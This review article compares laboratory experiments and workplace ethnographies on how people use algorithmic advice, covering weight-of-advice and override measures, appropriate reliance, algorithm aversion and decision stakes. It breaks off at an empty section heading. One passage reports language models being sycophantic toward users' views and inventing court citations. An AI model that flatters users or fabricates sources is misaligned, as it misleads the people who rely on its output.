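# Why laboratory experiments and workplace ethnographies disagree about the use of algorithmic advice

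## What do laboratory studies and workplace ethnographies say about algorithm use, and where do they conflict?

Algorithmic advice is a score, forecast, recommendation or draft that a computer system gives to a person who makes the final decision. A judge may receive a risk score for a defendant before passing sentence, and a radiologist may receive computer-drawn marks on a scan. Researchers study how people use such advice in two main ways. Psychologists and economists run experiments, often online and often only minutes long, in which they control the advice and measure the response. Sociologists and scholars of organisations observe people in a workplace for months. The two groups often reach different conclusions about how much people use algorithms, which makes it hard to predict what will happen after a court or hospital installs one.

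In *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore asked participants to guess a man's weight from a photograph. Participants then saw an estimate of 163 pounds, attributed either to an algorithm or to other people, and guessed again. An accurate second guess earned entry into a raffle for $10. On average, participants moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the estimate when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from other people.

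Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, observed breast radiologists at a large American teaching hospital. On a typical day, each radiologist evaluated over 100 patients, averaging under three minutes per case. After forming her own view of a mammogram, the radiologist clicked to display an AI tool's marks on the image. The marks usually differed from her judgment, and she usually gave the marked areas a cursory look and moved on. One radiologist said, "It's not worth my time to evaluate it."

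### How the studies work

The photograph task is a judge-advisor experiment: a person gives an estimate, sees advice, and gives a final estimate. The usual result is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from first estimate to advice that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A participant who first estimates 183 pounds, sees advice of 163 and ends at 173 has moved 10 of a possible 20 pounds, so the weight on the advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the estimate did not move, and 1 means the participant fully adopted the advice.

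In a vignette study, participants read about a situation and say how they would feel, choose or act, and their answers have no consequences. Vignette studies and judge-advisor experiments are both laboratory methods in the broad sense, but vignette studies record people's predictions about themselves rather than the actual behavior that judge-advisor experiments record.

In workplace ethnography, researchers observe people at work over a long period, usually adding interviews and documents. Lebovitz and colleagues, for instance, spent ten months and over 500 hours in the hospital. "Case study" is a looser term for research inside an organisation that already has the technology, and it may rely on surveys or interviews with little observation.

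Two other designs, field experiments and natural experiments, fall between laboratory experiments and ethnographies. In a field experiment, a researcher randomly assigns a tool, or a way of using it, among people doing their ordinary work. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes one from telemarketing, in which Jia and colleagues randomly assigned 3,144 customers to 40 sales agents who worked with or without help from an AI chatbot. In a natural experiment, a rule or event, rather than a researcher, changes who receives advice. *Toward human-centered AI management* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2024) mentions a similar study, in which Lix and Valentine compared freelancers' reactions to a platform's rewards before and after the removal of an AI-based scoring system. Something else may have changed at the same time, which is a weakness of such comparisons.

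"Use" also has several meanings. For *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, Yu, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector, and they distinguish three levels of use. Adoption means that the organisation installs a tool. Consultation means that a worker looks at its output (Yu and colleagues call this "decision-maker adoption" and reserve the term for voluntary, consistent use). Reliance means that the output changes a decision. A hospital can buy a tool that its doctors never open, or that they open every day without ever changing a diagnosis.

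Distinguishing adoption, consultation and reliance explains some of the confusion. In a judge-advisor experiment, the researcher fixes adoption and consultation by showing participants the advice whether they want it or not, so only reliance can vary. In the breast clinic, reliance was low even though adoption was complete and the radiologists routinely clicked to display the tool's marks. A log of those clicks would have shown heavy use.

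### Workers with AI managers

In research on AI management, experimental findings are more negative than field findings, the reverse of what one might expect. AI management means that algorithms allocate tasks to workers, monitor them or evaluate them. The worker no longer makes the decision, so the topic is related to algorithmic advice but not part of it. It is included here because Dong and colleagues compare the methods directly.

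In the vignette studies that Dong and colleagues reviewed, people expected to dislike AI managers. They imagined holding back their feelings, losing autonomy and motivation, receiving poor evaluations of their work and feeling less committed to their employer. In the case studies, workers were sometimes comfortable disclosing emotions to a computer, sometimes felt empowered, and were willing to trust the procedure as fair. The comparison on commitment is weaker than it looks, because the vignette studies asked about attachment to the job while the case studies measured productivity, which can rise even when workers like their employer less.

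Dong and colleagues trace the gap to biases in both methods. People overestimate how strong and lasting their emotional reactions will be and underestimate how well they will adapt. Imagining themselves in a subordinate position makes this worse because it puts them on the alert for threats. Participants who have never had an AI manager may also draw on press coverage, much of it about harsh conditions in Amazon warehouses. And participants may replace a hard question ("how would I feel once I had worked like this?") with an easier one ("do I want to switch?"), to which the natural answer is no. These biases would all make vignette results too negative.

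Case studies avoid these problems because the workers have experience with the system. But the studies cover only the sectors that adopted AI management early, and only the workers who joined or stayed. Workers who fear for their jobs may tell a researcher what they think management wants to hear. The studies also seldom have a comparison group with a human manager. Dong and colleagues conclude that case studies are probably too positive.

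They then collected two data sets of their own. In a survey of 488 people in the UK, 66% disapproved of replacing human managers with AI managers, about twice the share who disapproved of AI assistants (34.5%) or AI co-workers (29.6%). The beliefs most strongly linked to lower acceptance were that an AI manager would take away people's autonomy (r = −0.46) and that it would leave them no way to appeal (r = −0.43). Belief in the AI manager's competence was much more weakly linked to acceptance (r = 0.15).

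The other study was a field experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small paid tasks. Dong and colleagues recruited 504 workers to complete a 100-item personality test, which took about 15 minutes. They told 266 of them that an algorithm would judge whether they had taken the test seriously, and told the other 238 that a researcher would. A $1.30 bonus depended on the verdict. The next day 363 workers came back for their result, and Dong and colleagues deliberately gave half of these a wrong one, so that some diligent workers learned that they had failed and would get no bonus. (They explained the deception afterwards and paid what they owed.)

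Whether the manager was an algorithm or a researcher made no significant difference. Under the algorithm, 63.9% of workers took the test seriously, compared with 64.3% under the researcher. The team's Bayesian analysis found these data about 26 times as likely if the two groups did not differ as if they did. Return rates were also close, at 73.7% and 70.2% respectively. Motivation and willingness to work under the same kind of manager again did not differ either. Diligent workers resented an unjust verdict equally from either manager. The manager's identity came closest to having a significant effect on careless workers' fairness ratings (p = 0.07).

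Dong and colleagues interpret this result as falling between the two literatures, since workers showed less hostility than people predict in vignettes but none of the gains that employees report in case studies. That interpretation seems fair but limited, because "management" here meant a single pass-or-fail verdict on a short questionnaire. The workers had no boss to see again, no colleague to complain to and no career at stake. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that marketplaces like Mechanical Turk lack long-term commitments and physical contact, that Mechanical Turk workers are younger and better educated than American workers overall, and that the finding may not carry over to drivers, dispatchers or office staff. More than a quarter of the workers dropped out before the questions on fairness and future commitment.

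The experiment shows that one mild form of AI management provoked little reaction, but it leaves open how much of the gap between vignettes and case studies comes from people mispredicting their own reactions. No group of participants read a description of this same task and predicted how they would react to it, and the survey asked different people in a different country more general questions. The team plans further tests in more lifelike settings such as the video game Minecraft, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *AI, Work & Governance*.

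### Professionals with AI advisers

For advice to professionals, the conflict is reversed. Judge-advisor experiments often find that participants move substantially towards the algorithm's number, while observers in real workplaces often find that professionals carry on as before. The breast radiologists are one example, and criminal court judges in Pennsylvania are another. According to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), these judges overwhelmingly ignore the recommendations of a risk assessment instrument that the state introduced for sentencing in 2020. Christin's *Algorithms in practice* (2017), which draws on ethnographic work in newsrooms and criminal courts, is also about the gap between what algorithms promise and what people do with them.

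Ethnographers find less use of algorithms than experimenters do, which Dong and colleagues' account of the biases can't easily explain. If workers under observation exaggerate their satisfaction with a tool to please their superiors, ethnographers should find more use. Bad forecasting doesn't explain much either, because participants in a judge-advisor experiment aren't asked to predict their own feelings. The gap over advice therefore probably has a different cause from the gap over management.

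This conflict is a tendency across two bodies of work, though, and a single study can easily go against it. In the same hospital, Lebovitz and colleagues found that lung radiologists regularly incorporated their AI tool's results into their final diagnoses. Many experiments, meanwhile, find resistance. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) of consumer experiments with 76,142 participants, reports an average response to AI of −0.21 standard deviations, a small aversion.

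### Four candidate explanations

At least four explanations are available, and more than one may be true.

The studies may measure different quantities. A weight of advice of 0.45 means that the average participant stayed closer to the first guess than to the advice, so the gap between that participant and a radiologist who "ignores" her tool may be smaller than it seems. Algorithm appreciation is also relative, meaning that people gave more weight to a number from an algorithm than to the same number from other people. Nobody in the breast clinic tested how the radiologists would have treated identical marks from a colleague, and perhaps they would have dismissed those too. If measurement is the main problem, much of the conflict should disappear once researchers record the same level of use in the same way.

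Many experiments also recruit online workers with no training in the task, whereas ethnographers follow professionals with years of training. A review of how researchers measure reliance, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), cautions that studies of crowd workers capture only a general notion of how people make decisions with AI. In one of Logg and colleagues' experiments, national security professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did. If the difference in participants explains the disagreement, professionals should resist algorithmic advice even in a laboratory, where they have no queue of patients and no supervisor.

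Alternatively, the situation may matter more than the person in it. Unlike a participant in an experiment, who has one task, plenty of time and no one to answer to, a professional has a workload, established routines, colleagues with opinions and possibly the risk of a lawsuit. One of Yu and colleagues' interviewees from the legal field said that "it is now a little shameful to even just use ChatGPT for legal work". *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) tests that kind of worry in a field experiment on an online labour platform, by randomly varying whether the people who evaluate workers can see how far those workers relied on AI. In the consumer meta-analysis, however, experiments closer to real conditions found less aversion to AI, which is the opposite of what one would expect if real settings always discouraged use. Each feature of a situation therefore has to be studied separately to learn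 whether it matters and in which direction.

Finally, experimenters and ethnographers may be studying different tools. Experimenters can choose the advice that participants see. In the photograph task, it was 163 pounds, almost exactly the man's weight of 164. About a third of the studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* simulated an AI system instead of using a working one. Ethnographers study the tool an organisation has bought, and the organisation has to agree to let them in. The breast radiologists complained that their tool flagged harmless scars and stable benign tissue, although published research put its detection rate near that of trained radiologists.

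The laboratory and workplace studies also differ in the tasks they examine. A meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, summarised in MIT's *How we really judge AI*, proposes that people favour AI only when they think it is more capable than a human and see no need for personal treatment. Guessing a stranger's weight from a photograph plausibly meets both conditions. Diagnosis may well not meet the second, at least for the clinician who told Yu and colleagues that the best doctors "personalize their decisions around the patient". If so, the same radiologist could follow an algorithm closely when guessing weights and ignore one at work, and both studies would have described her correctly.

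## How is reliance measured, and can the measures be compared?

Experimenters usually report how far participants moved towards the advice. Employers' records show how often workers departed from it, and surveys show how much people say they trust it. Researchers use all three measures as evidence of reliance, but the same behaviour can look like heavy use on one and neglect on another. Some of the disagreement between laboratory and workplace studies could therefore come from differences in how they measure reliance.

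### Weight of advice

The weight of advice divides the distance a person moved by the distance to the advice, so someone who first estimates 40, sees advice of 60 and ends at 50 gets a weight of 0.5. The formula puts all numerical tasks on one scale, whether people are guessing kilometres or calories. It also seems to pick up a stable difference between people. Rebholz, Röseler and Groß, in *Assimilation to External Cues*, reanalysed three published experiments with 344 participants and found high reliability for advice taking, meaning roughly that people who moved a lot on some questions tended to move a lot on others. (They found no reliability for anchoring, the pull that an arbitrary number exerts on an estimate.)

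The weight-of-advice formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because it then divides by zero. Those cases drop out of the average, even though the person and the algorithm agreed completely. When the advice is close to the first estimate, small revisions produce extreme values. Someone who starts at 40, sees advice of 41 and settles on 43 gets a weight of 3.

Researchers handle extreme weights of advice in different ways, which can give different results. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, set weights above 1 to 1 and weights below 0 to 0. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) does the same in a supplementary summary, which also leaves out rounds where the advice was less than five units from the first estimate. Its main method finds the single weight that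 best fits all the rounds, so each round counts in proportion to the square of the gap between the first estimate and the advice. Suppose a participant has a weight of 0.5 in a round with a gap of 20 and a weight of 3 in a round with a gap of 1. The plain average is 1.75. Reducing the 3 to 1 gives an average of 0.75. The pooled method gives about 0.51, because the second round counts 1/400 as much as the first.

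Even without extreme values, the weight depends on how far the advice is from the person's first estimate. Schultze and colleagues asked 27 students to make 60 estimates each of the distances between European capitals. The advice supposedly came from a successful earlier participant, but a computer generated it by raising or lowering the student's own first estimate by 5% to 75%. When the advice was closest, students kept their first estimate in about 80% of cases. The average weight rose steeply as the advice moved further away and then slowly declined. A second experiment, in which 31 students estimated the calories in foods, found the same pattern. Two experiments can therefore report different weights for equally receptive people because the advice in one was closer to participants' first estimates.

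The students also grew more confident after seeing advice close to their own estimates, even though they hardly changed those estimates. The measure doesn't capture this gain in confidence, which seems to me its most important gap for anyone interested in workplaces.

 A doctor who feels reassured by a tool that agrees with her has used it, but her weight of advice is zero or undefined. (The supposed adviser in these experiments was a person, so the size of the effect may differ for algorithms.)

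Finally, the formula needs a first estimate. Few people at work write down an answer before looking at the advice, and asking them to may change their behaviour, since it makes them think about the case first and gives them an answer to defend. In *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena of information sampling*, Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024) object that ratio formulas tie research to one kind of experiment, and propose estimating the weights by regression instead. A poster by Rebholz (2023) applies the method to the experiment in which Logg and colleagues compared national security professionals with lay people. The professionals treated algorithmic and human advice alike, so the low weight they gave the algorithm was not a sign of algorithm aversion.

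### Switching, choosing and overriding

Many decisions at work are choices between distinct options, such as approving or refusing a loan, rather than estimates on a scale. For such decisions, experimenters often use the switch fraction, the share of cases of initial disagreement in which the person changes to the algorithm's answer. They may also report the agreement fraction, the share of all final decisions that match the algorithm's. The agreement fraction is easy to misread as reliance, because two competent judges will agree on most cases without consulting each other.

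An experiment by Kornowicz and Thommes (2024), in *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?*, shows how much the switch fraction and the agreement fraction can differ. They asked 216 online participants to judge from patient data whether someone had cardiovascular disease, and from match statistics whether the home team had won a football match. Participants made 20 decisions of each kind. A machine-learning model also judged every case, but participants saw its answer only when it differed from theirs, which happened 31% of the time. They switched to the model's answer in 45% of those cases, which is the switch fraction. The agreement fraction, which also counts the cases where they agreed with the model from the start, works out at about 83%.

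Other experiments ask people to choose, before a series of forecasts, whether their own forecasts or the algorithm's will count. This records a real commitment, often with money at stake, but people can't combine the two forecasts. If 100 people would each move 40% of the way towards the algorithm's forecasts when allowed to, all of them might still keep their own when forced to choose, and measured reliance would be zero.

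Organisations more often record overrides. Suppose a bank's software makes 1,000 recommendations to a loan officer. In 900 cases, she would have made the same decision without the software. She disagrees with the other 100 recommendations and rejects 60 of them. Her override rate is 6%, which looks like near-total compliance, but she has rejected 60% of the recommendations that could have changed her decision.

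Her override rate would also be 6% if she had disagreed 600 times and followed the advice in 540 of those cases. Override records can't distinguish these two officers because they don't show what each would have decided alone. If she never overrides advice she agrees with, 60 overrides are compatible with any number of disagreements from 60 to 1,000, so she could be rejecting anywhere from 6% to 100% of the advice she disagrees with. The override rate can also fall without any change in her attitude. If the bank retrains the software to imitate her past decisions, its advice will differ from her judgement less often.

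Kornowicz and Thommes's data follow the same pattern, with less extreme numbers. Participants rejected 55% of the advice they saw, but these rejections made up only about 17% of all their decisions.

### Trust, preferences and usage logs

Asking people how much they rely on a system is easy and works in any setting, but their answers only partly match their behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported more reliance followed the AI's advice more often (r = 0.43), but self-reports accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they did so, and about 7% of the variation in how often they used the AI's explanations. Participants who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to report less reliance on the system.

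Stated preferences can be a poor measure of reliance. Kornowicz and Thommes let 109 of their participants choose whether the model would use facts selected by experts, by an algorithm, or by both working together. Of these, 48% chose both, 32% chose experts alone and 20% chose an algorithm alone. But the selection method had no significant effect on how often people switched to the model's answer.

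People's trust in a tool can differ from their reliance on it, partly because they have other motives to use it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) mentions saving time and reducing workload. A worker with a long queue may accept recommendations from software she thinks is mediocre, and a survey would record her low opinion of the software but not her reliance on it.

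Usage logs record behaviour without relying on anyone's memory or candour, and they cover every worker and every day. But a record that a worker opened a recommendation shows only that they consulted it, not that they relied on it. Where the software displays its advice automatically, the log may not even show that anyone looked. Logs are most useful for ruling reliance out, since a worker who never opened the recommendation and never heard about it from a colleague can't have relied on it.

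### Appropriate reliance

None of these measures shows whether people were wise to use the advice. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. Measuring any of the three requires a known right answer. Without one, a researcher who sees a doctor reject a tool's diagnosis can count the rejection but can't say whether it was under-reliance or good judgment. Experimenters solve this problem by choosing cases with recorded outcomes, but in many workplaces the outcome becomes known late or never, or experts dispute it.

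Even when a task has a right answer, accepting correct advice is little evidence of reliance if the person had already reached the same conclusion. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore measure how often people who were initially wrong switch to correct advice, and how often people who were initially right keep their answer despite wrong advice.

Kornowicz and Thommes did not set out to study appropriate reliance, but their figures allow the calculation. In the disagreement cases the model was right 62% of the time, and participants' final answers were right 47% of the time. Combined with the switch fraction of 45%, this implies that participants switched in about 44% of the cases where the model was right and about 46% of those where it was wrong. The switch fraction alone might suggest that people were weighing the advice case by case. In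 fact they showed no ability to tell good advice from bad, and they would have scored better by following the model every time. (Nobody had told them how accurate it was, and they received no feedback between decisions.)

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the recommendation, and separates the loss from following too often or too seldom from the loss from failing to tell cases apart. This distinction matters when researchers test ways to improve reliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to the advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the effect of the explanations did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect advice, and participants overrode incorrect advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as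 without them (40.0%). If advice is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more often will raise the overall score, even if they are no better at judging it.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a 2026 review by Raees and Papangelis, examines how researchers apply these measures. It covers 22 studies, selected from 729 search results, that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. Twenty of the studies used novices, and seven simulated the AI. Twenty collected a first decision before showing the advice, at least in part of the study. The evidence on appropriate reliance therefore typically comes from untrained people answering the same question twice, which is unusual in real work.

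Thirteen of the studies measured over-reliance and only eight measured under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis regard the neglect of under-reliance as a gap in the field. This gap makes the studies harder to compare with ethnographies, where a frequent complaint is that professionals ignore their tools.

Labels such as over-reliance are also defined inconsistently. Under one approach in the review's table of definitions, a person over-relies if she was wrong from the start, received wrong advice and kept her answer. The over-reliance formula in the appendix counts only people who changed a right answer to a wrong one. Two studies could therefore report different rates of over-reliance from identical data. The appendix also inverts the fraction for weight of advice, which would turn the 0.5 in the first example into 2.

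### When the advice is generated text

Most of these measures assume that advice is a number or a yes-or-no answer. A language model may produce a legal brief, a diagnosis with reasons or 50 lines of code, and the user can keep one part, rewrite another and delete the rest. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have developed reliance measures mostly on classification tasks with a fixed right answer, and that generated outputs often have no such answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes the same point about personal and moral advice.

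The share of the model's text that survives editing can be used as a substitute measure, but it can overstate or understate reliance. A lawyer might keep 95% of a drafted letter and change only the settlement figure, the one decision that mattered. Or she might rewrite every sentence but keep the argument, in which case measured reliance would be close to zero even though the substance came from the model. She also usually has no first draft of her own for comparison. If she asked for the letter before thinking about the case, she had no initial position, so the weight of advice and the switch fraction are both undefined.

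The model's answer may also shift towards the user's view. Ibrahim and colleagues describe language models as sycophantic, meaning that they tend to agree with what users already believe. If a doctor mentions her suspected diagnosis in the question, the model may repeat it in the answer. Her final decision will then match the output, but the match is weak evidence that the model influenced her.

A more promising approach is to split the output into parts that someone can check. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of lawyers who filed a court brief citing six cases that a language model had invented. Accepting those citations was over-reliance, whatever the quality of the brief as a whole. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* also splits up reliance itself, recording separately whether participants followed the recommendation, used the explanation and used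 the evidence. Checking parts works less well for tone, strategy or emphasis, which have no agreed right version.

Ibrahim and colleagues also looked for over-reliance outside the laboratory. They took 1,339 reports from the AI Incident Database, a collection of reported harms and failures, and used three language models to identify those in which people had relied on AI without adequate checking. They counted an incident only if all three models agreed. The number of such incidents has grown as AI has spread. But the database can't be used to calculate a rate of over-reliance, because it includes only failures that somebody noticed and reported, and doesn't record how often people relied on AI safely. It contains even less about under-reliance, since ignoring a good suggestion rarely leads to a reported incident.

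### Which measures can be compared?

Some pairs of measures are two versions of the same number. Others need information that studies often don't collect.

| Measures | What the comparison requires |
|---|---|
| Agreement fraction and override rate | They add up to 100%, provided that both cover the same recommendations |
| Switch fraction and override rate | The number of disagreement cases, which means knowing what workers would have decided alone |
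| Weights of advice from two experiments | Similar distances between first estimates and advice, and the same treatment of extreme values |
| Weight of advice and switch fraction | A yes-or-no decision, or knowledge of the point at which a change of estimate changes the decision |
| Over-reliance in two studies | The same formula, a known right answer, and cases and advice of similar difficulty and accuracy |
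| Self-report or usage logs and any measure of reliance | A check, for that tool and those workers, that the two rise and fall together |

The link between weight of advice and switching matters most for explaining why laboratory and workplace studies disagree. For a yes-or-no decision, each disagreement case has a weight of either 0 or 1, so the average weight equals the fraction of cases in which people switch. When people instead estimate a number that feeds into a decision, they can move toward the advice without changing the decision. Suppose a loan officer refuses applicants whose chance of default is above 20%. She puts one applicant's chance at 10%, the software puts it at 24% and recommends refusal, and she moves halfway, to 17%. She still approves the loan. An experimenter would record a weight of 0.5, and the bank would record an override.

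People who give advice an average weight of 0.45 in a laboratory could therefore override software very often at work, even if they behaved the same way in both places. They could also override it very rarely, if most cases lie far from the threshold and the software seldom disagrees with them about those cases.

This probably doesn't explain everything about the breast radiologists. Their tool usually disagreed with them, so there were plenty of disagreement cases. Some radiologists may have become slightly more worried about a patient without changing the diagnosis, which neither an observer nor an override record would have detected. But they looked only cursorily at the marked areas, which suggests that many of them gave the advice little weight on any measure.

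## What do experiments with algorithmic advice find, and do stakes, pay and participants matter?

The two best-known experimental papers on algorithmic advice seem to contradict each other. In one, people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts tended to bet on their own, worse forecasts instead. In the other, people moved their estimates further towards a number when they thought an algorithm had produced it. The first result seems much closer to how the breast radiologists behaved. If conditions at work resemble those in the first paper, the laboratory and the workplace may disagree less than they seem to.

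### Watching a model make mistakes

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to act as business school admissions officers. Participants read details about real former students, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted each student's percentile in the class. A statistical model made predictions from the same information.

The experiment had two stages. In the first, one group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the right answer after each. A second group saw the model's forecasts and the right answers, a third did both, and a control group skipped the stage. In the second stage, everyone chose once, for ten more students, whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay. Each forecast within five percentiles of the truth earned $1.

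In the first study, which had 361 participants, the model's forecasts missed by 22 percentiles on average and the participants' own by 27. Relying on the model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, against $1.38 for relying on themselves. But participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had just seen it forecast more accurately than they did.

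Two further studies used an easier task, ranking American states by their number of departing airline passengers. People made nearly twice as much error as the model, but seeing it perform still made them less likely to choose it. The effect was smaller, though. Rough estimates from the published test statistics, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1, put the association between seeing both forecasters perform and rejecting the model at 0.38 in the first admissions study and 0.15 in the larger airline study, which had 1,036 online participants. Among participants in that larger study who thought the model more likely than themselves to make perfect forecasts, 63% chose it if they had not seen it perform, and 55% still chose it if they had.

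Participants' estimates suggest that seeing the model's mistakes made them more realistic about its accuracy. In the first study, the control group guessed that 47% of the model's forecasts would fall within five percentiles of the truth, while participants who had watched only the model guessed 28%. The bonuses imply a true figure of about 18%.

Participants who had seen both sets of forecasts were less realistic about their own. They estimated that 32% of their forecasts would fall within five percentiles of the actual result, but only about 14% did. They still rated the model slightly higher, at 37%, yet they were among the people least likely to choose it. In all four studies that varied what people saw, seeing the model perform lowered confidence in the model, but seeing a person perform lowered confidence in the person in only one. Most participants who were equally confident in the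 model and the human chose the human.

People often have high expectations of a new tool at work, so some loss of enthusiasm after the first few weeks may be a sensible correction. Participants in these experiments made the mistake of correcting their estimate of the model without similarly correcting their estimate of themselves.

### The same advice under two labels

Logg and colleagues ran six experiments. In most of them, they gave everyone the same advice and changed only its stated source. The first was the photograph task. In another, participants predicted where songs would place on the next week's Billboard chart. In a third, they played matchmaker, predicting how attractive, funny and enjoyable one stranger would find another.

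| Task | Participants | Weight on advice from an algorithm | Weight on advice from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Chart positions of songs | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Attraction between strangers | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| The photograph again, with a university's participant pool | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The advice was an average of earlier participants' guesses. Averaging is a simple algorithm, so the team could truthfully describe the number as coming from people or from an algorithm. This design isolates the effect of the label, but no participant responded to the output of a complex model.

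Logg and colleagues showed the materials from the matchmaking experiment to 119 researchers, many of them recruited through the mailing list of a society for the study of judgment, and asked them to predict the result, with a chance at $100 for accuracy. The researchers expected participants to give human advice more weight, by 0.14 on average, but participants gave the algorithm's advice more weight, by about 0.11. Graduate students and senior researchers made the same mistake.

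People who prefer algorithmic advice can still underuse it. In an additional experiment, 671 people made estimates and received advice either from one randomly chosen person or from an algorithm that drew on 314 people. To be as accurate as possible, they should have moved their estimates about halfway towards the single person's and nearly all the way to the algorithm's. On average, they moved 24% of the way towards the person's and 34% of the way towards the algorithm's. They gave the algorithm more weight but fell further short of the ideal, because its advice was so much more useful.

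### Why both results can be true

The two papers gave people different ways to respond. Dietvorst and colleagues required an all-or-nothing choice, which can miss partial shifts toward the advice that the weight of advice records.

Laboratory experiments and workplace studies also compare the algorithm with different alternatives. In the experiments in the table, the alternative was another person's advice. At work, it is usually the professional's own judgment, and people tend to overrate their own judgment. Logg and colleagues tested how much this matters with the airline task, asking 403 participants to choose before anyone had made or seen a forecast. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when it was their own. Confidence in the algorithm was almost the same in both groups, so the drop came from people trusting their own estimates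 more than another participant's.

Whether people saw the algorithm make errors best explains the contradiction. Participants in the label experiments never learned whether the advice was right. Those in the control groups of the 2015 studies had not seen the model perform either, and they chose it at least about as often as they chose the human. On this reading, the papers describe how people treat an algorithm before and after they have watched it fail. The 2015 paper's title mentions "seeing them err", but, as Logg and colleagues complain, later researchers often cite the paper as evidence of a general dislike of algorithms.

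Seeing errors does not always have this effect. Logg and colleagues mention older work by Dijkstra in which people kept agreeing with a computer's arguments after seeing it make mistakes. *Blame the machine?*, an experiment on personnel decisions, cites a finding by Dietvorst and Bharti that people tended to forgive an algorithm's errors when the errors were small and the outcome was fairly predictable. Any forecast of how users will react therefore needs to account for the size of the errors and the nature of the task.

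Another proposal is that people dislike giving up authority. *We and It* (Chugunova and Sele, 2020) reviewed 118 experiments on how people interact with machines and concluded that people are willing to rely on algorithmic support, sometimes too much, but resist handing over the decision. This fits both papers, since participants who chose the model in the 2015 paper gave up ten forecasts at once, while those who received advice in the 2019 paper still made the final decision. It also fits *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), which found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

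But this account makes the workplace harder to explain. The breast radiologists kept full authority over the diagnosis, so on this account they should have been happy to use their advisory tool, yet they mostly dismissed its marks. They resembled the practised participants of 2015 in the two other respects, because the alternative was their own judgment and they had seen their tool flag harmless scars.

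### Imagined stakes

In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) tested whether the seriousness of a decision changes people's willingness to use an algorithm. They asked 143 German students to imagine running a business. Each student read about one of six services and chose whether an algorithm or human experts would carry it out. The instructions gave the algorithm a 70% chance of success and the experts a 60% chance. A draw from a pack of cards determined whether the service succeeded. Students received €2 for taking part and another €4 if it did.

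| Service | Average gravity, from 0 to 10 | Share choosing the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Reading MRI scans | 9.4 | 54% |
| Driving passengers | 8.9 | 52% |
| Assessing criminal case files | 8.7 | 45% |
| Choosing recipes for meal boxes | 7.9 | 61% |
| Matching people for dates | 6.3 | 75% |
| Forecasting the weather | 5.5 | 76% |

Overall, 51% chose the algorithm for the first three services and 71% for the other three. The team had expected people to take more care over grave decisions and so pick the better option more often. They call the opposite result a tragedy because people avoid algorithms most where avoiding them does the most damage.

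But the six services differ in more than gravity. *The Tragedy of Algorithm Aversion* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, claimed that gravity was the only difference between the two groups. The 2023 version drops this claim and lists complexity, subjectivity, moral aspects and familiarity as other possible influences. It also tests all ten ways of dividing the six services into two groups of three. The split by gravity gives the clearest difference (p = 0.014), but a split by how widely people already use algorithms for the task comes close, at 68% against 53% (p = 0.056). A sample of 143 is too small to separate these explanations.

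Filiz and colleagues answer that a regression on each student's own rating of gravity, regardless of the service, shows the same pattern. Each extra point on the scale lowered the chance of choosing the algorithm by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 7.3). This is limited support, because students' ratings depended heavily on which service they had read about. As the team suggests, a cleaner test would vary the gravity within one service, for example by comparing MRI scans for minor and life-threatening conditions.

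The stakes were not real either. No patient's scan depended on the answer, and choosing the human experts reduced a student's expected payment by only 40 cents. Students could therefore express unease about machines reading scans, or doubt that the stated 70% was realistic for a self-driving car, while losing very little money. A hospital doctor faces real consequences but also has information that the students lacked, such as how the tool performed last month. The experiment therefore shows that a serious setting makes people warier of algorithms in the abstract, but it provides little evidence about what they do when the danger is real.

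Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether the seriousness of an imagined decision matters. Filiz and colleagues cite a vignette study by Castelo and colleagues that found different levels of distrust in different contexts, and another by Renier and colleagues in which the size of the consequences made no difference. *Blame the machine?* compares promotions and dismissals, which both change an employee's life. In an online experiment in 2018, 288 graduate students and young professionals in Germany could let an algorithm decide whom to promote or whom to dismiss. They tended to delegate dismissals more readily than promotions. This tendency depended strongly on whether they could try the algorithm first and on how much they trusted human and machine forecasts. If dismissal is the more serious decision, this result contradicts the pattern in Filiz's data. When a decision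 is serious, people can want a human in charge but also want someone else to make it.

### Pay for accuracy

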